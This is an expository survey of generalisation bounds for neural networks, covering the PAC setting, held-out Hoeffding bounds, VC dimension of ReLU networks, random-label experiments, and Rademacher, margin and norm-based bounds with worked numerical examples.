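# Norm-based and sample-dependent generalisation bounds for neural networks

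## What a generalisation bound states

A generalisation bound is a theorem that limits how much worse a trained model does on new data than on its training data. In *Generalization bounds for deep learning*, Valle-Pérez and Louis (2020) trace statistical learning theory, the field these theorems belong to, to Vapnik and Chervonenkis, who began to study the convergence of error rates in the 1960s, and to Valiant, who proposed the "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning framework in 1984. The models here are neural networks, which are functions with many adjustable weights that training tunes until the outputs fit a set of labelled examples.

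Most generalisation bounds for neural networks state that the error on new data is at most the error on the training data plus a complexity term. Norm-based bounds compute this term from the norms of the network's weight matrices. Other bounds let the term vary with the data. Papers call these bounds sample-dependent, data-dependent, instance-dependent or pointwise, but these words do not all mean the same thing.

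### The setting and its one large assumption

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, introduce the setting with a visitor to a Pacific island who wants to predict from a papaya's colour and softness whether it will taste good. The visitor tastes m papayas and records each as a pair (x, y), where x is the features and y is the taste. These pairs form the training sample S. An unknown probability distribution D governs which papayas turn up and how they taste. The learning method takes S and returns a function h, which predicts a taste for any papaya. The hypothesis class H is the set of all functions the method could return. For a network with a given architecture, H contains every function that some setting of the weights produces.

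Two error rates matter. The training error L_S(h) is the share of the m training examples on which h errs. The true error L_D(h) is the probability that h errs on a fresh example from D. The generalisation gap is the difference, L_D(h) − L_S(h). The visitor can compute the training error but not the true error, because nobody on the island knows D, and a bound is a way of getting from the one to the other. (Many authors call the true error the "risk" or the "generalisation error".)

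The bound assumes that the training examples are drawn independently from D and that the fresh example comes from the same D. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, calls this the only unverifiable assumption in the model and adds that the strength of every result depends on it. He gives the example of predicting rain from pressure and cloud cover. One day's weather is not independent of the next day's, so the assumption is strictly false, but he thinks it is a reasonable approximation for days that are far apart. Theorems of this type do not cover a fresh example from a different distribution, such as a papaya from another island.

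### Reading a bound aloud

Valle-Pérez and Louis write out the quantifiers that many papers leave implicit. With error rates for the two quantities, and c for the complexity term, the general form is:

For every distribution D, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of S, every h in H satisfies L_D(h) ≤ L_S(h) + c.

Because the theorem holds for every distribution D, a user can apply it without knowing anything about papayas, but c has to be large enough for the least favourable distribution.

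The phrase "with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of S" allows for unlucky samples. Suppose that 70% of the island's papayas are tasty and the visitor tries five. The chance that all five are bad is 0.3 to the fifth power, or about 0.24%. A visitor with that sample may well conclude that every papaya is bad, and will then be wrong 70% of the time. No method can exclude such samples, so the theorem allows the bound to fail with probability at most δ, and 1 − δ is the confidence level. A smaller δ makes c larger.

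The bound covers every h in H because the learning method picks h after seeing S, so we don't know beforehand which function it will pick. A class has uniform convergence when training error and true error are close for all its functions at once.

Finally, the inequality bounds an average. L_D(h) is the probability that h makes an error on a fresh input from D, so it does not depend on any particular test input x. The statement holds for every distribution and every function, but not separately for every input. The two probabilities in it are also easy to confuse. In "with 95% confidence the true error is at most 3%", the 95% refers to the training samples that might have been drawn and the 3% to the inputs that might come next. Neither figure describes a particular input, such as the papaya in the visitor's hand.

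A bound is vacuous when it is no tighter than a limit that holds trivially. For example, an error rate cannot exceed 1, so a theorem that bounds it by 1.4 is true but uninformative. Vacuous bounds are common for neural networks, and even a non-vacuous bound can be far above the measured error.

### The memorising classifier

A low training error does not by itself imply a low true error, as Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David show with an example. Papayas are distributed uniformly over a square of area 2, and the tasty ones are those in an inner square of area 1. The predictor returns the recorded taste if a papaya exactly matches one in the training sample, and "not tasty" otherwise. Its training error is 0 on any sample. Its true error is 1/2, because a finite sample has probability zero under D, so the predictor is wrong almost everywhere in the inner square, which has probability 1/2. A thresholded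 polynomial can represent this predictor, as one of the book's exercises asks the reader to show, so the example is less artificial than it looks. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David also give an everyday version, a spam filter that stores every e-mail its user has marked as spam and bins only exact matches.

A harsher variant, the memorising classifier, is more useful for testing theorems. It returns the stored label on each training input and errs on every other input. If no single input has positive probability, its training error is 0 and its true error is 1. Nobody could build it on purpose without already knowing the right answers, but a theorem about all functions in a rich class must still cover it, because the class contains it.

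Any proposed bound can therefore be checked by applying it to the memorising classifier. If the bound is correct, either its value is at least 1 or an identifiable assumption rules the classifier out. A formula that used only the training error and the number of examples would give the memorising classifier the same small value as a network that had learned something. It would then be wrong on every sample, whereas a valid bound may fail on at most a fraction δ of samples. The check also applies to bounds that vary from input to input. The memorising classifier is right at each training input but wrong at inputs arbitrarily close to it, so closeness to the training data guarantees nothing without a further assumption relating the model's errors at neighbouring inputs.

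### The simplest valid bound

Kawaguchi, Kaelbling and Bengio (2017), in *Generalization in Deep Learning*, say the main difficulty is that the learned function depends on the same sample used to evaluate it. The memorising classifier does well on its training sample because of this dependence. Evaluating the function on fresh data removes the dependence, and estimating its error rate is then like estimating a coin's bias from independent flips.

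Suppose h is fixed after training, and we draw n further labelled examples from D that were not used in training, called the held-out set. Let Z_i be 1 if h errs on the i-th example and 0 otherwise. The Z_i are independent, each with mean p = L_D(h). Write q for their average, the held-out error. The concern is that q underestimates p by some ε or more.

Pick any λ > 0. The bad event p − q ≥ ε is the same event as exp(λ Σ(p − Z_i)) ≥ exp(λnε). By Markov's inequality, a non-negative random quantity reaches a level a with probability at most its mean divided by a. Because the Z_i are independent, the mean of the exponential is a product of n separate means, one for each example. Each p − Z_i has mean zero and stays within an interval of length 1, and a lemma of Hoeffding's limits the mean of exp(λ(p − Z_i)) to exp(λ²/8) in that case. Together these steps give

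P(p − q ≥ ε) ≤ exp(−λnε + nλ²/8).

The right-hand side is smallest at λ = 4ε, where it equals exp(−2nε²). This is Hoeffding's inequality. Set it equal to δ, solve for ε, and the bound follows: with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the held-out set,

L_D(h) ≤ q + √( ln(1/δ) / 2n ).

With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the square root is about 0.012. A model that errs on 3% of the held-out examples therefore has a true error of at most about 4.2%, at 95% confidence. The two-sided version, which limits how far q can be from L_D(h) in either direction, replaces ln(1/δ) with ln(2/δ), which raises the slack to about 0.014. Neither version depends on the number of weights, so the slack is the same for a linear rule and for a network with a billion parameters.

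Hoeffding's form of the bound is convenient but not the tightest. Langford works with the exact binomial distribution of the number of errors and gives several approximations to it, one of which uses the smaller variance at low error rates. With 300 errors in 10,000, this approximation limits the true error to about 3.5%, compared with 4.2% from Hoeffding's form. With no errors, the limit drops to ln(1/δ)/n, or 0.03%. Langford calls the exact version "essentially, perfectly tight", because for any classifier whose true error is large enough, the bound fails on exactly a fraction δ of the draws. A better theorem therefore could not tighten the bound on the same quantity using the same evidence.

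Using a held-out set has two drawbacks. First, the set must not influence the choice of h. If someone trains 1,000 models and keeps the one with the lowest held-out error, the bound must cover all 1,000, which requires a union bound that adds up their failure probabilities. With 10,000 held-out examples, this raises the two-sided slack only from 0.014 to 0.023. Second, the held-out examples could have been used for training. Langford notes that for some natural learning problems, the additional examples would reduce the true error from 0.5 to 0. He also wants bounds from the training sample because many learning algorithms choose a function by its training error, and a bound based on held-out error does not explain when that works.

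The union bound also gives the crudest bound from training data alone. The lecture-note chapter *Generalization*, from a 2024 course on the theory of neural networks, derives it for a finite class H. The slack becomes √((ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) / 2m), where |H| is the number of functions in the class. A network with one million weights, each stored in 32 bits, can compute at most 2 to the power of 32 million functions. With 60,000 training examples the slack is about 13.6, so the bound is vacuous for this network, because the bounded quantity cannot exceed 1. The theorem is still correct, and the memorising classifier is not a counterexample to it. Much of the later work on generalisation bounds is an attempt to replace ln|H| with something smaller.

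### Tight, and still silent about the input

Consider two models, each with a true error of 3%. The first model's errors are scattered across all sorts of papayas with no visible pattern. The second misjudges every papaya of one variety, which makes up 3% of the island's crop, and no others. If their held-out errors are equal, the two models have the same bound, so a visitor cannot tell from the bound that the second model will be wrong about every papaya of that variety. More held-out data would not help, because the slack would shrink towards zero and the bound would settle at 3%, the correct average error for both models.

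A loose bound is too far above the true error. Not depending on the input is a separate problem, because a bound that is the same for every input may equal the true error exactly and still leave open whether to trust the model on a particular one.

The same held-out data can also give bounds for smaller groups of inputs. If the variety had been singled out in advance, Hoeffding's inequality could be applied to just the 300 or so of the 10,000 held-out papayas that belong to it. The resulting bound would have a slack of about 0.07, small enough to reveal the second model's failure on that variety. The slack grows for smaller groups because they contain fewer held-out examples. With a single example it is about 1.2, which makes the bound vacuous, and most inputs have no held-out example at all. Any guarantee for a single input therefore has to use information from other inputs, which requires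 an assumption about how the inputs are related.

### Four things a bound can depend on

The value of a generalisation bound can depend on four things: the hypothesis class H, the learned function h, the training sample S and the test input x. A given bound uses only some of them.

A bound based on the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a class of functions is, uses only H, δ and the number of examples, so its slack is known before any data arrive. Valle-Pérez and Louis call such bounds uniform and data-independent.

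A hypothesis-dependent bound changes with the function that training produced. Bounds based on the size of the learned weights are one example. *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (Li and Xu, 2026) gives another, replacing the complexity of the class with a quantity d(f) that depends on the individual function f. The gap is then at most a constant times √((d(f) + ln(1/δ))/n), simultaneously for all f in the class. "Pointwise" here refers to points in the space of functions, not to individual inputs.

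A bound based on Rademacher complexity can depend on the training sample as well as the function class. This complexity measures how closely the best function in the class can match random plus or minus signs assigned to the training examples, on average over the signs. For linear functions whose weight vector has length at most B, *Generalization* shows that the complexity is at most BR/√m, where m is the number of training examples and R is the length of the longest input. Doubling the length of every input therefore doubles this limit. Some theorems instead use the average complexity over all samples of size m, which does not depend on the sample drawn. This is one reason authors disagree over whether Rademacher bounds count as data-dependent.

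Making a bound depend on the test input x requires a larger change than the other three dependences, because the left-hand side of the inequality has to change too. The true error is a single number, so if it stayed on the left, only the smallest value of the right-hand side would matter, and letting that side vary with x would gain nothing. An input-dependent bound must therefore limit something narrower than the true error. *Test Sample Accuracy Scales with Training Sample Density in Neural Networks* (2021) gives a separate error bound for each activation region, a set of inputs on which the network behaves as a single linear function.

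A bound's complexity term can depend on both the learned function and the training sample. Li and Xu, for example, compute theirs from the features that a network's layers produce on the training inputs, and they describe the guarantee as hypothesis- and data-dependent. The guarantee still gives one number per trained network.

The terms used for bounds are not a reliable guide to what the bounds depend on. Authors often call a bound data-dependent when its right-hand side mentions only the learned weights, usually because the training sample determined those weights. Valle-Pérez and Louis similarly call bounds of this type automatically data-dependent, once an assumption about the algorithm restricts which function a given sample can produce. "Sample" normally means the whole training set, but in the title of *Test Sample Accuracy Scales with Training Sample Density in Neural Networks* a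 test sample is one input. "Instance" is also ambiguous. For Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David an instance is a single point of the input space, while Kawaguchi and colleagues use "problem instance" for a distribution together with a training sample, so "instance-dependent" could refer to either. A reader can determine whether the bound in a particular theorem depends on the individual test input by keeping the trained network and its training sample fixed, replacing one test input with another, and checking whether the bound's value changes.

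## Bounds from VC dimension

The union bound depends on the number of functions in the class, which is infinite when the weights are real numbers. Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971), in *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities*, instead counted the different labellings that the functions can produce on m inputs. Functions with two possible outputs can produce at most 2^m labellings, however many functions there are, and many classes produce far fewer. Vapnik and Chervonenkis had drafted these results by July 1966 and announced them in 1968. They started from Bernoulli's theorem, by which the observed frequency of a single event approaches its probability as trials accumulate, and asked when this happens for a whole class of events at once, judged from the same sample. Here, each function h corresponds to one event, that h errs.

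### Shattering

A class H shatters a set of inputs if its functions can produce every possible assignment of 0s and 1s to those inputs. The VC dimension of H is the size of the largest set that H shatters, or infinity if there is no largest. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, define it as the largest m for which Π(m) = 2^m, where the growth function Π(m) is the largest number of labellings that H produces on any m inputs.

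Half-planes are the usual example. If each papaya is a point in the plane, with colour on one axis and softness on the other, a half-plane classifier predicts "tasty" on one side of a straight line. Three points that do not lie on a line have eight possible labellings. A half-plane can produce all of them, because a line can separate any corner of a triangle from the other two or leave all three on the same side. Half-planes therefore shatter these three points.

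Half-planes cannot shatter any set of four points. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, any half-plane that contains the three corners also contains the inner point. If the points are the corners of a convex quadrilateral, no line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other, because the diagonals cross. If three of the points lie on a line, no half-plane contains the outer two without the middle one. Since half-planes can shatter some sets of three points but no set of four, their VC dimension is 3.

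The VC dimension is useful because the number of labellings a class produces grows slowly once the number of points, m, exceeds it. Half-planes produce at most m² − m + 2 labellings of m points, which is 14 of the possible 16 for four points and 9,902 of about 10^30 for 100 points. For any class of VC dimension d, the number of labellings of a set of points is at most the number of its subsets that the class shatters, and each of those subsets has at most d elements. For m ≥ d, this bounds the growth function by Π(m) ≤ (em/d)^d, where e is about 2.718. The growth function is therefore either 2^m for every m or at most a polynomial in m.

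Half-planes have three parameters, which equals their VC dimension, but this match is particular to linear classifiers. The functions that output 1 where sin(ax) is positive have a single parameter, a, yet their VC dimension is infinite, because the digits of a can encode any labelling of any number of suitably placed points.

### The theorem and its proof

Yu, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability*, give the textbook form of the result. For a class of VC dimension d and a training sample of m examples:

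For every distribution D, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of S, every h in H satisfies |L_D(h) − L_S(h)| < √( (8d ln(2em/d) + 8 ln(4/δ)) / m ).

The bound is hard to prove because L_D(h) depends on how h behaves everywhere, so a count of labellings on finitely many inputs does not apply directly. The proof replaces L_D(h) with the error on a hypothetical second sample S′ of m further examples. Suppose some h has a gap of at least ε between its true error and its error on S. Its error on S′ is probably close to its true error, and so differs from its error on S by at least ε/2. By Chebyshev's inequality, this happens with probability at least one half when mε² ≥ 2. The chance that some h has a gap of at least ε is therefore at most twice the chance that some h has errors on S and S′ that differ by at least ε/2.

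Only the 2m inputs in the two samples matter now. Two functions that label all of them identically have the same errors on S and on S′, so there are at most Π(2m) cases to consider.

For a single case, pair the i-th example of S with the i-th example of S′ and flip a coin to decide whether to swap them. All the examples come independently from D, so swapping changes no probabilities. The difference between the two error rates is then an average of m terms with independent random signs, each between −1 and 1, and Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that it reaches ε/2 in size to 2 exp(−mε²/8). A union bound over the cases gives

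P(some h in H has a gap of at least ε) ≤ 4 Π(2m) exp(−mε²/8).

Substituting (2em/d)^d for Π(2m), setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for ε yields the theorem. In effect, d ln(2em/d) replaces ln|H|. With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the slack for half-planes is about 0.08.

The bound does not depend on the distribution D. Vapnik and Chervonenkis present this result as a sufficient condition for uniform convergence that depends only on the class of events, and they also prove a necessary and sufficient condition that takes the distribution into account. The bound does not depend on the training method either, so it holds even for a method that searches for the function with the largest gap.

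### The VC dimension of ReLU networks

Most networks use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs its input if positive and 0 otherwise. For ReLU networks with W weights (including biases) and L layers, Bartlett and colleagues prove that the VC dimension is at most of order W L log W. They also construct networks whose VC dimension is at least of order W L log(W/L). The two bounds agree up to a constant factor unless the number of layers is almost as large as the number of weights, and in practical networks it is far smaller.

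The proof of the upper bound fixes m inputs and lets the weights vary. For each input, every unit in the first layer is on or off depending on the sign of a linear function of the weights. These signs divide the space of weight settings into regions. Within one region, which first-layer units are on is fixed for each input, so the total input to each second-layer unit is a polynomial of degree 2 in the weights. The signs of these polynomials divide the region further, and the same step repeats at each later layer with the degree rising by one. Warren's lemma limits how many sign patterns a family of polynomials can have, and multiplying these limits across the layers bounds the number of ways the network can label the inputs. A first-layer weight is counted again at every later layer, which produces the factor L. If the activation function is instead piecewise constant, so that each unit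 outputs one of a few fixed values, the VC dimension is of order W log W at any depth.

The lower bound uses a network built as a look-up table. Each input specifies a row and a column. The labels for one row are the binary digits of a single weight, so the first layer selects the weight for the row and the remaining layers extract its digits until they reach the right column. Changing the stored weights can produce any table of labels, so the class shatters the set of all row and column pairs. The number of rows can be of order W. Extracting several digits at a time, as Bartlett and colleagues do, allows L layers to read a number of digits of order L log(W/L).

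Real networks store each weight in 32 bits or fewer, which rules out very long strings of digits but does little to make the VC bound useful. A network with one million 32-bit weights can represent at most 2^(32 million) different functions. Shattering k inputs takes at least 2^k functions, so the network's VC dimension is at most 32 million, which is still hundreds of times larger than many training sets.

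### The numbers for 50,000 images

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, work out a version with explicit constants. For two classes, the generalisation gap is at most twice the Rademacher complexity plus a small term for the confidence level, and the Rademacher complexity is at most 72 √(d/m). The complexity term is therefore

144 √(d/m).

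CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, has 50,000 training images. With m = 50,000, the term is below 1 only if d is less than 50,000/144², or about 2.4. Half-planes, which have a VC dimension of 3, give 1.1. For a network with a VC dimension of 1.65 million, roughly the number of weights in a small image classifier, the term would be about 830, and reducing it to 1 would take 34 billion training images. Jiang and colleagues' version for convolutional networks with several classes has a leading constant of 4,000 times the number of classes.

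Much of this comes from slack in the proof. The textbook form that Yu and colleagues give contains a logarithm that the 144 version avoids, but its constants are so much smaller that it is the better bound for any realistic sample size. At 50,000 examples and 95% confidence, it is below 1 for VC dimensions up to about 1,140. This limit is more than 400 times higher than the 144 version's, but still more than 1,000 times smaller than 1.65 million.

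### Why the theorem cannot be much better

A better proof could lower the constants again, but only so far. Suppose that H shatters some set of 3,125 inputs. Let D be the distribution that picks one of these inputs uniformly at random and labels it with a fresh fair coin flip each time. Every function then has a true error of exactly 1/2. In a training sample of 50,000, each input appears about 16 times, and its labels seldom split evenly. Because H shatters the set, it contains the function that outputs the majority label at each input, and the binomial distribution puts this function's training error at about 0.40. Any bound that holds for every distribution and every function in H must therefore allow for a gap of about 0.10 between training error and true error.

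With d inputs instead of 3,125, the same construction gives a gap of about 0.4 √(d/m) when m is much larger than d. The factor of 144 therefore cannot be reduced below about 0.4, and the dependence on √(d/m) cannot be improved. A theorem of this kind can guarantee a gap of at most 0.1 from 50,000 examples only if the VC dimension is at most about 3,100.

A better training method would not avoid the problem. Let H shatter 100,000 inputs, let D be uniform over them, and fix each input's label in advance with one coin flip. A sample of 50,000 examples reveals at most half of the labels. Averaged over the flips, any method is wrong on half of the unseen inputs, so its expected true error is at least 1/4. For any given method, some labelling must therefore produce an expected error at least this large, even though H contains a function that makes no errors on that labelling. The agreement region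 contains none of the unseen inputs, because at each one H contains functions that fit the whole sample and disagree with each other. Bartlett and colleagues cite a similar 1989 result by Blumer and others, that VC dimension asymptotically determines how many examples PAC learning requires.

Yu and colleagues prove a lower bound for two-layer ReLU networks. For some distributions that only a network of width at least W₀ can represent, every network that minimises the training loss on fewer than order W₀ examples has poor accuracy on new data. They also prove a narrower positive result. If a network of width W₀ can represent the distribution with a positive margin, order W₀² examples are enough for networks that minimise the training loss to predict new data accurately, even if they are wider than necessary. The constants depend on the margin and the input dimension, and the weights have to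 lie between −1 and 1. This bound is not subject to the lower limits above because it does not cover every distribution or every function in the class. Applying it to photographs would require knowing W₀, which is unknown.

### Networks that fit random labels

Distributions with coin-flip labels may seem artificial, and a defender of VC theory could reply that networks trained in practice have a much smaller effective capacity than their weight count suggests. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They took standard image classifiers, replaced every training label with a random one, and trained again with the same settings. A method with limited effective capacity should have failed to fit such data.

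The table gives CIFAR-10 results for four networks trained without explicit regularisation, meaning without methods such as weight decay that discourage complicated solutions. All four reached 100% training accuracy with the true labels. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so guessing is right 10% of the time.

| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
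|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Fully connected, 3 hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| Fully connected, 1 hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

Training on random labels took only a small constant factor longer than training on the true labels. Zhang and colleagues also replaced the images with random pixels, and the networks fitted those faster than they fitted real images with random labels, perhaps because noise images lie further apart. On ImageNet, with about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network reached 95.2% training accuracy on random labels, even though nobody had tuned its settings for that task. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only a fraction of the CIFAR-10 labels, the test error rose steadily with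 that fraction. The networks were memorising the corrupted labels while still learning the pattern that remained in the others.

The two runs of the small Inception network used the same architecture, images and number of examples. Both had a training error of 0, but the test error was about 14% with true labels and 90% with random labels. A complexity term computed only from the architecture, images and number of examples has the same value in both runs. Since a VC-type bound covers every distribution, including random labels, that value must be at least about 0.9, so it cannot explain why the gap with true labels was only 0.14. The same argument applies to Rademacher complexity, which ignores the training labels, and to uniform stability, which measures how much a training method's output can change when one example changes and also ignores the labels. According to *Understanding generalization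 requires rethinking deep learning?* (Bansal, Kaplun and Barak, 2020), the lesson is that training performance may reveal "nothing at all" about test performance.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether regularisation could preserve the class-wide account by confining training to a smaller class. With weight decay, the Inception and fully connected networks still fitted random labels on CIFAR-10. The penalty visibly limited memorisation only in the small AlexNet, which did not fit the random labels. Using weight decay and random cropping of the images together raised the Inception network's test accuracy from 85.75% to 89.05%, so most of its accuracy did not depend on them.

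Fitting one random labelling is weaker than shattering, which requires fitting every possible labelling. Zhang and colleagues partly close this gap by constructing a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + k weights that can fit any labels on n distinct inputs of k numbers each. The construction projects the inputs onto a line so that no two coincide, places the threshold of one hidden unit just before each projected point, and solves for the output weights one after another. For 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, cropped to 2,352 numbers each, this takes 102,352 weights, far fewer than any network in the table has. The construction proves that weights fitting any labelling exist, and the experiments show that ordinary training finds weights that fit random labels.

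These results are consistent with the VC theorem. A gap of 0.9 is well within a slack of several hundred, and the random-label runs are the kind of case that makes a large slack necessary. The experiment refutes the explanation that trained networks do well on new data because their function class is too limited to fit arbitrary labels. It does not rule out bounds that depend on the labels or the learned function, since such bounds can take different values for the two Inception runs. In 2019, Nagarajan and Kolter raised the separate question of whether these bounds can succeed while relying on uniform convergence.

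The puzzle of why large networks generalise predates the experiments by Zhang and colleagues. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) traces it to work by Bartlett in 1996 and by Neyshabur and others in 2014, and credits Zhang and colleagues with sharpening it. In March 2021 Zhang and colleagues published an updated version of their paper, *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*, and stood by their conclusion that neither the properties of the model family nor the regularisation used in training explains why large networks generalise. By then they described the experiments as a framework for examining proposed measures of generalisation, a use that does not depend on any one theory being right. A commentary published with the update, *Why Don't Today's Deep Nets Overfit to Their Training Data?*, agreed that there was still no conclusive answer,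 and added that several newer measures of a network's "effective number of parameters" correlated only weakly with its performance on new data.

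## Bounds from the size of the weights and the margin

A complexity term computed from the learned weights could be small for the true labels and large for the random ones in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. Bartlett (1998) proposed such a term long before those experiments, in *The sample complexity of pattern classification with neural networks*. Earlier theory suggested that the number of training examples should grow at least in proportion to the number of weights. Bartlett proved that if training finds a network with small weights and a small squared error on the training examples, its performance on new data depends on the size of the weights rather than their number.

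Small weights help because they limit how fast the output can change with the input. A network that fits arbitrary labels on closely spaced inputs needs large weights to compute a steep function, unless the scores that separate the classes are tiny. A norm-based bound therefore needs a measure of fit that depends on the size of the outputs, and a measure of how decisively the network classifies its training examples.

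### Fitting random signs

Rademacher complexity, the ability to match random signs, is the measure of fit. If ε_i is the random sign of the training input x_i, +1 or −1 with equal probability, then

Rad(H) = the average over the signs of the maximum over h in H of (1/m) Σ ε_i h(x_i).

If the functions output only +1 and −1 and H shatters the training inputs, then for every choice of signs some function in H matches them all, and the complexity is 1. If H contains a single function, the terms cancel on average and the complexity is 0. Halving the outputs of every function in H halves the complexity, although no predicted label changes. The VC dimension stays the same, because it depends only on which labellings H can produce.

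The proof that links Rademacher complexity to the true error follows the VC proof through the random swaps, which produce the random signs. It then keeps the maximum over H instead of counting labellings. For any loss between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of S, every h in H has an average loss on fresh examples of at most the sum of three terms: its average loss on S, twice the Rademacher complexity of the losses, and 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2m)). With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the last term is about 0.018.

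The argument for networks extends a short derivation of the limit BR/√m for linear functions. Let h(x) = w·x, where w has length at most B and each input has length at most R. The sum Σ ε_i h(x_i) is the inner product of w with v = Σ ε_i x_i, so its largest value is B times the length of v, reached when w points along v. The cross terms between different inputs cancel on average, so the average squared length of v is Σ‖x_i‖², which is at most mR². The average length of v is therefore at most R√m, whatever the number of coordinates, and multiplying by B/m gives the limit.

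### The margin

*Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* (Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, 2017) defines the margin of an example as the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. When a network scores a photograph 7 for "cat", 4 for "dog" and 1 for "ship", the margin is 3 if the correct class is "cat" and −3 if it is "dog".

An error count ignores the size of the scores, so the proof works with a ramp loss instead. For a threshold γ, the ramp loss is 1 when the margin is negative, falls in a straight line to 0 as the margin rises to γ, and stays at 0 from there on. It is never below the error count and never above the count of examples with a margin of at most γ. Because its slope is 1/γ, it multiplies the Rademacher complexity of the scores by at most 1/γ. For two classes and a single score whose sign gives the label, this yields

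L_D(h) ≤ (share of training examples with margin at most γ) + 2 Rad(H)/γ + 3√(ln(2/δ)/2m).

A larger γ shrinks the second term but moves more training examples below the threshold. A union bound over a grid of thresholds and norm limits lets the user choose γ after training and insert the norms of the network that training produced, at the cost of a logarithmic term. (Anyone can compute these norms, unlike the norms of the unknown target function that some other bounds contain.)

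The bound depends on the ratio of complexity to margin, and neither is informative alone. Multiplying the last layer of a network by 1,000 changes no prediction, but every margin and the norm of the last layer grow 1,000-fold, so the ratio stays the same. Nagarajan's thesis, *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), warns against a formula that contains the margin but no norms. For a network that fits random labels, scaling up the last layer would drive such a formula towards 0 while the true error stayed near 90%. *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017) explains that norms without the margin are also uninformative, because shrinking the last layer lowers the norm without changing any prediction.

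The ratio also rules out the memorising classifier. If the score changes by at most s times the distance between two inputs, a prediction with margin γ cannot flip within a distance of γ/s of the input. The memorising classifier flips arbitrarily close to each training input, so it has no finite ratio s/γ.

### Peeling off one layer at a time

We still need to bound Rad(H) for networks. Let A_1 to A_L be the weight matrices of a ReLU network with L layers and a single output score. Let F_j be the Frobenius norm of A_j, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2015), in *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks*, bound Rad(H) by removing the layers in order, starting from the output.

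The last matrix is a single row of weights, so the linear argument applies to it. The best row points along the vector Σ ε_i z_i, where z_i is the output of the last hidden layer on x_i. This contributes a factor of F_L and leaves the length of that vector to be bounded.

The next step handles the hidden layer that produced z_i. The squared length of the vector is a sum over the layer's units, and each unit contributes in proportion to the squared length of its incoming weights. Since F² limits the total of these squared lengths, the maximum is reached when the whole total goes to the one unit that fits the signs best. The layer therefore reduces to a single unit and contributes a factor of F_{L−1}. Adding units does not raise the maximum, so the bound does not depend on the network's width.

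That unit still has its ReLU. A ReLU never increases the distance between two numbers and maps 0 to 0, so it can add only a limited amount to the ability to fit signs. Removing it costs a factor of 2, because the sum of signed outputs can be large in either direction and the proof has to cover both. What remains is the length of a sum of signed outputs from the layer below, and the same step applies again. At the bottom only Σ ε_i x_i is left, with an average length of at most R√m. Collecting the factors gives

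Rad(H) ≤ 2^(L−1) · R · F_1 F_2 … F_L / √m.

### Four bounds and their dependence on depth

The first bound in this line is older than the peeling argument. For networks of sigmoid units, whose activation is a smooth step, let a limit the sum of the magnitudes of the weights into each unit. In the conference version of the 1998 article, Bartlett (1996) gives the rate at which the misclassification probability converges to an error estimate computed from the training set. Up to logarithmic factors it is

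(ca)^(L(L+1)/2) · √(ln k / m),

where k is the number of input coordinates and c is a constant. For five layers the exponent is 15, so doubling the weights multiplies the term by 32,768.

Dividing Neyshabur and colleagues' complexity bound by the margin gives the second:

2^(L−1) · R · F_1 F_2 … F_L / (γ√m).

The exponent is now L, with an additional factor of 2 for each hidden layer. Neyshabur and colleagues determine which norms in a family remove the bound's dependence on width. Limiting the length of each unit's incoming weight vector does not achieve this beyond two layers. If 100 identical copies replace a hidden unit and a new unit averages them with weights of 1/100, the function stays the same, but the averaging unit's weight vector has length only 1/10. Repeating this at further layers makes the norms arbitrarily small without making the class less flexible. The Frobenius norm prevents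 this because the 100 copies raise the norm of their own layer tenfold.

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky replace most of the Frobenius norms by spectral norms. The spectral norm s_j of a matrix is the largest factor by which it stretches any vector, and it is never larger than the Frobenius norm. Their bound also uses a reference matrix for each layer, fixed before training. For each unit, take the distance between its incoming weights and the corresponding row of the reference matrix, and let t_j be the sum of these distances over layer j. Up to logarithmic factors the complexity term is

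(R · s_1 s_2 … s_L / (γ√m)) · ( Σ_j (t_j/s_j)^(2/3) )^(3/2).

The gain can be large. The 1,000 × 1,000 identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, has spectral norm 1 and Frobenius norm 31.6. Over five such layers, the product of Frobenius norms is about 32 million. The product of spectral norms is 1, and the second factor is about 11,000 if the reference matrices are zero. The second factor is 0 if the reference matrices are the identity, which Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky recommend for residual networks, where each layer adds a correction to its input.

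Their proof replaces each layer's matrix with the nearest member of a finite list, instead of peeling. Each later layer j multiplies the resulting error by at most s_j, so the product of spectral norms determines how fine the lists have to be. The number of combinations is the product of the lists' lengths, and its logarithm plays the role that ln|H| played in the union bound.

Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2017) point out in *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks* that this bound still grows with depth. If the reference matrices are zero, each ratio t_j/s_j is at least 1, so the second factor is at least L^(3/2). Even if the spectral norms multiply to 1, the bound becomes vacuous once L is of order m^(1/3), or about 37 layers for 50,000 examples.

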